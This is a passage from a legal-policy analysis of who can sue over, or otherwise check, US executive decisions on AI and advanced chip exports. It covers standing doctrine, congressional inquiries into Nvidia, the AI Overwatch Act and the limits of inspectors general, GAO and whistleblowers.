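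A suit now would face a ripeness objection, since courts don't decide disputes that come too early. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), states challenged a presidential memorandum about excluding immigrants without legal status from the census count used to allocate House seats. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the dispute was "riddled with contingencies and speculation". The states' best answer would be a 2018 Ninth Circuit ruling in favour of San Francisco and Santa Clara County, which had sued over an order threatening to cut off grants to "sanctuary" cities. The court accepted that a credible threat to the counties' budgets was a sufficient injury. It was also not persuaded by a clause saying that officials would apply the order consistently with law, and the December order contains a similar clause.

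The broadband money would make a good test, but the administration has been slow to set the terms. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that runs the programme, postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which of them were ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it assigned part of the money to a new round of bidding and left other uses for later (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States were still waiting for an answer at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

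Delay suits the administration because a state that hopes for the money has a reason to go easy on AI companies and no refusal to challenge in court. If NTIA did refuse a state its share because of an AI law, the state would have lost a definite sum and could sue at once. Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal* reports that nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over a March 2026 order on diversity programmes that binds states when they act as federal contractors.

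A state may also accept federal money rather than refuse it over conditions it disputes. In November California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband funds while disputing federal conditions that consumer advocates say would effectively nullify its net neutrality law (Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Those conditions concern telecoms, but a state with an AI law could face the same choice.

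### Members of Congress

Legislators who lose a vote generally lack standing to challenge the result in court. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the President cancel individual items of spending after signing a bill, arguing that it reduced the value of their votes. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that they lacked standing because the alleged injury belonged to Congress as an institution and affected all members equally. The Court also gave some weight to the lack of authorisation from either chamber. The next year, New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers, who had lost money through the President's cancellations, challenged the same law and won.

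The potato growers' case shows why courts can deny standing to legislators when a restriction or a cut injures someone else, who can sue instead. Relaxing an AI safeguard may leave no such party, and denying standing to legislators may then leave nobody able to sue.

A legislature suing as a whole can have standing where individual legislators would not. After Arizona's voters transferred congressional redistricting from the legislature to an independent commission, both chambers voted to sue. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the legislature had standing because the change would nullify any map it might pass, but ruled for the commission on the merits. The Court noted in a footnote that the case did not settle whether Congress can sue the President. In 2019 it held that Virginia's House of Delegates could not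 appeal alone to defend a districting plan, partly because state law gave lawmaking power to two chambers and only one was in court.

Members of Congress have also tried a narrower claim, suing for documents. A 1928 statute requires an agency to provide information on request to any seven members of the House committee on oversight, or any five members of its Senate counterpart. Democrats in the House minority used it in 2017 to ask for records of the government's lease of the Old Post Office building in Washington to Donald Trump's company, and the agency refused. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held, two to one, that the members had standing because the statute entitled them personally to the information. The dissenting judge thought *Raines* barred the suit because the members wanted the records for Congress's work, not for themselves.

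The Supreme Court agreed to hear *Maloney* in 2023, but the members dropped the case and the justices vacated the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so the question remains open. If a court accepted the *Maloney* reasoning again, seven members could request the unpublished framework for testing frontier models and sue if officials refused. They would still have to overcome the government's objections about classified material.

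Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so they will no longer depend on the minority's statute. A majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without a judge's permission. It can also authorise a lawsuit in the chamber's name, an authorisation the plaintiffs in *Raines* lacked. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held, by seven votes to two, that the House has standing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House official. Three weeks later a panel of the same court ruled that no statute gave the House a right to bring the suit. McGahn testified only in June 2021 after a settlement, more than two years after the subpoena and under a new President.

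A chamber that sues because officials violated a statute has a weaker claim to standing than one that sues for documents. In 2019 the House sued over President Trump's spending on a border wall that Congress had declined to fund. The D.C. Circuit let it sue under the Constitution's rule that only Congress can appropriate money, but not under the APA. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling too, after the next administration stopped the spending.

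On that reasoning, the House could not sue merely because BIS had ignored ECRA's ban on fees. It would have to argue that the 25 percent chip duty is a tax Congress never imposed, and so takes away a power the Constitution gives to Congress. A joint suit by the House and Senate would also avoid the problem that defeated Virginia's House of Delegates. But the government would cite Section 232 as Congress's permission, and with Nvidia's sales to China stopped, hardly anyone is paying the duty. A judge might also ask why Congress did not repeal the duty, though a repeal would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

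### Rights to information

Congress can create legal rights whose violation counts as an injury, and rights to information are the most successful example. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters believed that AIPAC, which lobbies on relations with Israel, had spent enough on elections to count as a political committee and so had to publish its donors and spending. The commission disagreed, but the statute let any "party aggrieved" by such a decision sue.

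The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the voters had standing because they were denied information that would help them judge candidates and that, in their reading of the law, they were entitled to. It did not matter that every other voter lacked the same information, because the loss was concrete. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the voters' complaint was no different from anybody else's.

The Freedom of Information Act works in much the same way. Anyone who asks an agency for a record and is refused can sue without explaining why they want it. A plaintiff seeking a developer's test results or the unpublished testing framework would have standing but would probably lose, because the act exempts classified material and confidential business information.

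*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limited Congress's power to create standing by statute. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked consumers as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and a class of 8,185 people sued under a statute that let consumers claim damages. The Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover for the false label, which for the other 6,332 had stayed in a file. Congress can create a legal right and let people sue over it, the majority wrote, but they have standing only if the violation caused them a concrete harm, one that resembles an injury courts have traditionally recognised. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought that a violation of a person's own statutory right had always been enough.

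Some class members also complained that TransUnion had sent them required information in the wrong format. The majority said these plaintiffs had shown no harmful consequences, and contrasted their case with *Akins*, where the statute required disclosure to the public. So a law that required developers to publish safety tests could probably support suits by people who wanted to read them, especially if they could say what they would do with the information. But a law probably could not create standing just by declaring every American injured by an untested model.

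Ordinary citizen suits, in which a statute lets any person sue over a violation, meet the same limit, as the wildlife groups found in *Lujan*. They work when the plaintiffs can describe an effect on their own lives. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who lived near a South Carolina river had stopped fishing and swimming there because a waste company was discharging too much mercury. The Court let them sue without proof that the mercury had damaged the river, because their fear was reasonable and had changed their behavior. That reasoning helps people near a known source of pollution much more than people worried about an AI model on a server in another state.

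Justice Kennedy suggested in *Lujan* that Congress could define new injuries and chains of causation if it identified the injury and connected it to the people it allowed to sue. For example, Congress might find that hospitals are especially exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and let them challenge the withdrawal of a testing rule. Under *TransUnion*, courts would give that finding some weight, but a judge would still have to agree that the harm is real.

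### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, in the government's name, and keep between 15 and 30 percent of what the court awards. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that these whistleblowers have standing even though the fraud did not harm them, because Congress has in effect assigned them part of the government's claim.

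The act could cover some misconduct involving frontier AI. If a supplier falsely told the Department of War that its model had passed a required security test, the supplier's own engineers could sue. The act also covers companies that avoid paying money they owe the government, including customs duties. An importer that undervalued its H200s by $400 million would avoid $100 million of the 25 percent duty. The act triples the damages, so an employee who proved the fraud could receive between $45 million and $90 million, enough to overcome most people's reluctance to sue. It would be harder to use the act against an exporter that falsely certified that no American customer's order was late, because the exporter uses the certificate to obtain a licence, not money.

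Whistleblowers cannot use the False Claims Act to sue the executive branch. Their right to sue comes from the government's claim against a company, and the government has no claim against itself to assign. The Justice Department can also take over a whistleblower's case and ask the judge to dismiss it.

Defendants say that the arrangement is unconstitutional because it lets people enforce federal law without being appointed by an official. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused Florida Medical Associates and others of overcharging Medicare. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed her case on that ground in 2024. The ruling was the first of its kind and built on doubts that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had raised the year before (Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*). On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit,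 a federal appeals court, reversed her. It held that the act does not violate the rules on appointing officers, but sent back the question whether the act takes away the President's power to execute the laws (Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits (Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

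If the Supreme Court decided that only officials answerable to the President may enforce public law, the ruling would threaten private fraud suits under the False Claims Act and perhaps citizen suits against polluters or AI companies. The same reasoning would apply less strongly to suits to stop the government from breaking the law, because those plaintiffs would not be doing the executive's job of pursuing private offenders.

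### What the AI bills offer

Most AI bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 that mention lawsuits are concerned with suing companies.

| Measure | Who could go to court | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Users and the government | AI companies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed 2025) | Employees who suffer retaliation | Their employers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | The government, for penalties | Developers |
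| Bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 | The government, to block a model | The developer |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The state attorney general, and employees who suffer retaliation | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | The state attorney general | Developers |

Blackburn's draft is the most generous to the public. According to the news site PYMNTS, it would let users sue over death, illness, mental anguish, property damage and financial loss caused by AI models. These claims would arise after the harm, so they would do little to prevent a catastrophe beyond making developers more careful.

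*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, under a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore go before a judge before its model was blocked, which is better protection than Anthropic had in June, when a letter was enough to close its models. But the test closely resembles the one that defeats private plaintiffs, and officials would have some of the same difficulty proving that an unprecedented disaster is imminent. They would have the advantage of having tested the model. No reported provision would let the people at risk challenge officials' failure to act.

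The *Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would rely on private auditors to check developers, and no agency could veto a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Without a veto or a licence, there would be no federal approval of a model to contest. The draft would also override many state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that overriding state laws makes it harmful overall as written. Public Citizen objects that it would take powers from the states in exchange for federal safeguards that do not yet exist. A state whose AI law Congress overrode would have much weaker grounds to sue, because its injury would come from a valid statute and not from an official exceeding their authority.

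For now, people who cannot sue the government are suing the companies. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In November four non-profits asked a court to freeze frontier development at five companies, including Anthropic and Google, citing the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The non-profits rely on California law (Associated Press, 2026, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*).

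Article III's standing requirements bind only federal courts, so if state law allows it, a state court can hear a plaintiff whom a federal court would have to turn away. This helps plaintiffs suing a company but not those suing BIS or the Department of War, because the government can move a suit against federal officials into federal court.

### Whether Congress should widen access

The case for wider rights to sue is strongest where Congress has already set a clear limit on officials and nobody enforces it, as with ECRA's fee ban. Wider rights would also partly answer Justice Jackson's complaint about moneyed interests. Such rights have produced results before, as when a court ended the delay in regulating hexavalent chromium.

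Opponents of a looser standing rule can point out that attorneys general of one party now routinely sue a President of the other, and that a looser rule would move more national policy into courts the plaintiffs have chosen. Private plaintiffs are not accountable to anyone, and a company could use a public right to sue for commercial ends, for example by contesting a competitor's safety certificate to delay the competitor's release. Developers would also use wider rights, and they can afford more lawyers than safety groups can. If every new testing rule brought a dozen lawsuits, an agency might decide that issuing one was not worth the trouble. Some decisions also depend on intelligence that judges probably should not weigh.

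These objections are strong against a law letting any person sue over any federal decision on AI, which would achieve little anyway because most plaintiffs would still lack a concrete injury. The objections are much weaker against narrow rights. Congress could let injured parties use the APA to enforce ECRA's express prohibitions, while leaving security judgments to BIS. Rival chipmakers and cloud companies would then have a normal claim instead of a nearly impossible one, although they might still prefer not to bring it. Congress could also require agencies to publish specific documents by specific dates, such as a summary of each frontier model test with the dangerous details removed, and let anyone sue for a missing one. That would fit *Akins*, and judges would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

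## Oversight that needs no plaintiff

A senator who objects to a chip licence can question the Commerce Secretary about it without showing that it injured her. Auditors, journalists and shareholders can also look into decisions that no court will review. Most of them can only expose a decision, though a few can stop one.

### Advance notice of arms sales

The President must notify Congress before the government agrees to a large foreign arms sale. Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. Any senator can force a vote on such a resolution, even if party leaders would rather avoid it.

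The President can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the 1970s Congress gave itself the power to block an arms sale by a vote of both chambers that the President could not veto. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a House vote to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, after the Justice Department had let him stay. The Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule officials only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. Congress changed the arms law in 1986 to comply with the ruling.

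As a result, 34 senators who side with the President can save a sale that the other 66 and the entire House oppose. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by this procedure. Within months of the change, both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over Iran, which let him skip the waiting period for about $8 billion of arms for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, he vetoed all three, and the Senate fell far short of overriding him. In December 2020 the Senate narrowly rejected resolutions against selling F-35s and drones to the Emirates, so the political route had already failed when the think tank sued over that sale.

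Notice has had more effect through bargaining. Reagan dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win the votes he needed. The State Department also consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before it gives formal notice, and by custom it waits if one of them objects. Senator Bob Menendez held up bombs for Saudi Arabia this way for almost a year, until Trump ended the delay by declaring an emergency. No statute requires the department to wait, and in early 2025 it went ahead with arms for Israel over Representative Gregory Meeks's objection.

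### The AI Overwatch Act

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a version of this system for chips in December 2025, as the administration moved to allow H200 sales. His AI Overwatch Act would have required notice to Congress before adversaries could buy any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

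On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the final text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed, though both chambers still have to vote on the text. One of the other bills would make BIS require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

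The act would now ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban would need no further vote. For other advanced chips, the act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. If that process works as it does for arms sales, a President who wanted to sell H200s could veto Congress's objection, and only 34 senators would need to back the veto.

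The ban could also help plaintiffs. Under Katsas's test in *Changji*, a company that sues BIS outside the APA must identify a clear and specific prohibition, and a licence for a banned chip would violate one. A rival chipmaker might still need to prove it was losing sales, but it would have a much better claim than anyone has against the H200 licences. This assumes that the final text neither bars such suits nor lets the President waive the ban.

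Putting the measure in the defence bill makes it harder to veto, because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Lobbying is a bigger threat to the measure than a veto. Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar proposal removed from the previous year's bill. At a hearing, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting Banks's own proposal.

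### The inquiries into Nvidia

Letters are the easiest form of oversight, but officials can ignore them. In March 2026 Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick*, 2026). Licensed Nvidia H200 chips still reached China that August.

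Congressional committees can learn more than the public. ECRA requires BIS to give licensing information to a committee that oversees export controls if its chair or most senior minority member asks. Warren and Meeks read the first H200 licence this way. They could not describe it publicly, because members may disclose such material only if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Democrats will have the majorities to make that decision from January 2027.

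The more serious inquiries began in November 2026, after a newspaper report. Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that officials suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the inquiry then stalled.

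The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce had opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June, after which the Justice Department took the lead on the criminal side. The two accounts are compatible, since the departments did not address whether Nvidia's lawyer intervened. No charges against Megaspeed are public.

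The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported. Democrats also began examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials had influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). But as the minority, Democrats could not issue subpoenas without Republican votes.

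Republican chairmen could use their committees' oversight powers, and several were angry enough to try. Lutnick agreed to testify before Scott's committee on 10 December, then withdrew. Scott called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and issued document-preservation orders covering Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Lutnick then accepted a new date, 17 December. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that on 3 December the committee authorised Scott to subpoena him if he failed to appear. Huang had meanwhile testified behind closed doors to two House committees, according to *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (CBS News, 2026), before answering senators in public.

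The questioning has produced information that a lawsuit probably would not have. Senator Andy Kim said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. In an ordinary challenge to a regulation, the agency has to give the court the record behind the rule. Congress exempted BIS from such challenges, so a committee is almost the only body that could have obtained this testimony.

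A committee has less power over an official who refuses to cooperate. In 2019 the House held another Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, in contempt for withholding documents about the census, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute him. A committee can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that took more than two years in the McGahn case. Lutnick gave in within days largely because the threat came from the President's own party.

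It is hard to say what the inquiries have changed. Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China in November, but Beijing was already refusing most deliveries. BIS tightened its rules on overseas data centres the same month, and the chip ban gained support. The scandal probably played some part in these changes. The hearings have mostly been about smuggling and favouritism, with much less attention to whether the government may lawfully charge for a licence, although Congress wrote the ban on fees.

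Congress can also refuse to pay for a decision. Since 2014 it has forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on preventing states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had complied with those laws could use the ban to stop their prosecutions. A similar clause could forbid BIS to spend money on licensing certain chips for China. To veto the clause, the President would have to veto the whole spending bill. Such clauses normally expire with the annual budget, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

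### Six identical letters about Anthropic

Some statutes require officials to inform Congress but give it no waiting period or vote. The defence statute behind one of Anthropic's two designations, for example, requires the Secretary of War to send the relevant committees a notice explaining the risk, the milder measures he considered and why he rejected them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had sent six identical notices to congressional committees. In each, he asserted that milder measures were not reasonably available, but he did not discuss any. A staff member could have found the omission by comparing the notice with the statute, yet Congress asked for nothing more. Government lawyers argued that the error was therefore harmless. Judge Lin replied that Congress's silence did not show what it would have done if Hegseth had briefed it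 properly.

Congress did not use the information in the notices. Its committees may have had a good reason not to pursue the matter, since Anthropic sued within a week and a judge was soon examining the same facts. But the omission had consequences only because Anthropic had standing and could use it as an extra legal argument. If the Secretary had owed Congress a notice about a decision that relaxed a control, nobody would have been in court to complain that it was incomplete.

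### Inspectors general and auditors

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from inside and reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general can open an inquiry on their own initiative and have a legal right to the agency's records. They can recommend changes but cannot reverse a decision.

The State Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed the 2019 arms emergency and concluded in August 2020 that the Secretary of State had followed the required procedure, noting that the law does not define an emergency. The office also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. Trump had dismissed Steve Linick, the inspector general who began the review, three months before the report came out.

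On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. A 2022 law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to each case, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. They had an obvious injury, a motive and a clear violation to challenge. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, partly because Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after 30 days' notice.

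The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine how BIS handled Nvidia's licences or the Megaspeed case. As of 1 December, though, Public Trust Tracker listed only BIS, the Justice Department and three House committees as reviewing the Megaspeed case.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it works for Congress. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO usually investigates because committee leaders ask it to or a statute requires it to. Agencies adopt roughly seven in ten of its recommendations within four years. A committee could ask GAO whether the chip charge breaks the fee ban. GAO's opinion would not bind BIS, but critics could cite it as an authority.

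GAO can also lack standing. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of the energy industry's meetings with his policy group. Judge John Bates held that the head of GAO had suffered no personal injury and that Congress as an institution had not asked for the records. GAO did not appeal.

### Overseers of secret programmes

When the Supreme Court decided *Clapper*, usually only government lawyers argued before the surveillance court. In 2015 Congress told that court to appoint an outside lawyer as amicus when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds this inappropriate. The amicus has a security clearance and can see the secret material the court considers relevant.

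Outside lawyers have sometimes made a difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was searching intercepted messages for information about Americans too freely. Judge James Boasberg largely agreed, and an appeals court upheld him the following year. The FBI then had to record its reasons for such a search before agents read the results. Nobody had to prove that the FBI had searched for information about them, the requirement that defeated the *Clapper* plaintiffs.

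This approach needs a court that is already reviewing the decision. No judge approves chip licences or the military's uses of a model, so there is no proceeding in which a court could appoint an amicus. Congress would have to create such a proceeding first.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency, can review counterterrorism programmes without a court case. It chooses its own subjects and can read classified records. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the bulk collection of telephone records had no viable legal basis. The Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion sixteen months later. But the board could only recommend ending the programme, and it had not examined it before the Snowden leak.

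In 2024 the board held a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism. The following January, Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. In May 2025 a judge held that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in July while the government appealed. Even with a full board, chip exports and the purchase of AI for ordinary military use would mostly be outside its remit.

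### Requests, leaks and shareholders

The Freedom of Information Act is of little use for chip licences because ECRA makes licensing information confidential. The D.C. Circuit held in 2003, under an earlier export law, that the Commerce Department could withhold details of licence applications from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons.

Freedom-of-information requests have revealed secret rulings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for a 2011 opinion in which the surveillance court had found part of an internet-monitoring programme unconstitutional. The government released it in August 2013. By then Snowden's leaks had made continued secrecy much harder to defend, so the request was only part of the reason for the release.

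Whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody outside the government would know to request. An intelligence official complained in August 2019 about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, while the White House was withholding military aid that Congress had approved. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the congressional intelligence committees on 9 September that a complaint existed. The White House released the aid two days later. GAO concluded the following January that withholding it had been illegal. Exposure appears to have reversed the decision, although senators of both parties had also been pressing for the aid's release.

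Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. In February 2025 he dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who ran the office that protects federal whistleblowers, and Dellinger dropped his lawsuit after an appeals court allowed the removal. An official who knows about an improper chip licence therefore has less reason to trust official channels and may go to a newspaper instead. The Megaspeed affair became public through a newspaper.

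Shareholders can inspect the records of a company that does not want to sue. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the two Nvidia investors in the January 2026 Delaware case alleged unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, and possible conflicts of interest. Delaware law gives shareholders access to records if they have a proper purpose and a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which is much less than proof. Since a 2025 amendment, they usually get formal documents such as board minutes, not executives' emails.

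If the records showed that directors had knowingly agreed to break the law, shareholders could sue them on the company's behalf. The suit could cost the directors money but would not cancel the government's charge. Shareholders have occasionally challenged a government charge itself. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), an investor with ten shares sued to stop his company from paying the new federal income tax. The company did not object to losing, and the Supreme Court struck the tax down.

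An investor who wanted to stop Nvidia from paying the chip duty might try the same thing. In theory, a safety group could buy a share and sue, even though the companies with standing do not want to. But modern courts usually let directors decide whether a company should contest a charge, and Nvidia's directors could reasonably say that paying 25 percent was better than losing the licences. The investor would also have to persuade a judge that a dispute over a federal duty belonged in a suit against Nvidia and not in the trade court.

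### What each check can do

| Check | Who can start it | What it can learn | Can it stop a decision? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-sale notice and disapproval | Any senator can force a vote | The main terms of the sale | Yes, but in practice only with two-thirds of both chambers | No sale blocked, some changed |
| AI Overwatch Act, if Congress passes it | Congress, for licences outside the ban | Proposed sales of advanced chips | The ban would, for at least 18 months | Awaiting final votes |
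| Committee inquiry | The chair, or members by letter | Testimony, documents and confidential licences | No, except through pressure | Got testimony from Nvidia's leaders and a promise to testify from Lutnick |
| Spending limit | Congress, through a spending bill | Nothing new | Yes, usually for a year | Has stopped some prosecutions |
| Notice without a vote | The official who makes the decision | What the official chooses to write | No | Six incomplete letters about Anthropic |
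| Inspector general | The inspector general | Almost all agency records | No | About 17 dismissed in one day |
| GAO | Usually committee leaders | Most agency records | No | Many recommendations adopted, lost its suit for Cheney's records |
| Surveillance court amicus | The court | Secret material in that case | Only by persuading the judge | Helped to tighten FBI searches |
| Privacy board | Its members | Classified counterterrorism records | No | Found telephone-records programme unlawful, lost its quorum in 2025 |
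| Information request | Anyone | Records that no exemption covers | No | Little use for export licences |
| Whistleblower | An insider | What the insider already knows | No, except through pressure | Probably helped to free the Ukraine aid |
| Shareholder suit | An investor | Company records | Rarely | Struck down a tax in 1895 |

Without a court, only Congress can directly reverse an executive decision on AI, and it must pass a law to do so. Other oversight bodies can embarrass officials or give evidence to Congress and plaintiffs, so their effect depends on someone else acting on what they find.

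### Whether political checks are the proper remedy

Much of what people dislike about decisions on AI is policy, which Congress is better suited than a court to handle. Legislators can act on a risk that nobody can quantify. They can weigh the danger of selling H200s against the danger of pushing China to build its own chips, and write a rule for the whole industry. Congress sometimes restrains a President even when his party controls it. In late 2026, Republican chairmen forced a Cabinet secretary to agree to testify and advanced a chip ban that Nvidia had fought.

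But political checks are unreliable because they depend on public attention and are slow. Warren, Meeks and Banks raised their concerns in March and got little response until a smuggling scandal made the subject popular. A poorly chosen list of trusted partners for early access to a model is unlikely to receive twelve hours of questioning. Seventeen months passed between Commerce's inspection of Megaspeed and the hearings, and during that time Nvidia shipped licensed chips to China that no hearing can bring back.

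The veto matters most when an official ignores an existing law. Congress passed the ban on licence fees in 2018, and the President signed it. If no court will enforce the ban and the President supports the fee, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to get back what it already enacted. Leaving a new policy choice to politics respects the voters, but Congress and the President had already made this choice. Defenders of the present system can reply that Congress knew about the 15 percent payment from August 2025 and could have cut BIS's budget or attached conditions to it. That is a fair criticism of Congress, but the ban remains law even if Congress fails to punish a violation.

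Congress could bar a licence from taking effect until both chambers approve it, as Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed for major arms sales in 2021. This would be consistent with *Chadha* because the approval would be a law. A President who wanted a sale would then need a majority in each chamber, instead of the just over a third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto. The rule would delay sales, and some harmless ones would fail because Congress never voted on them. BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, so the rule could work only for a short list of the most powerful chips.
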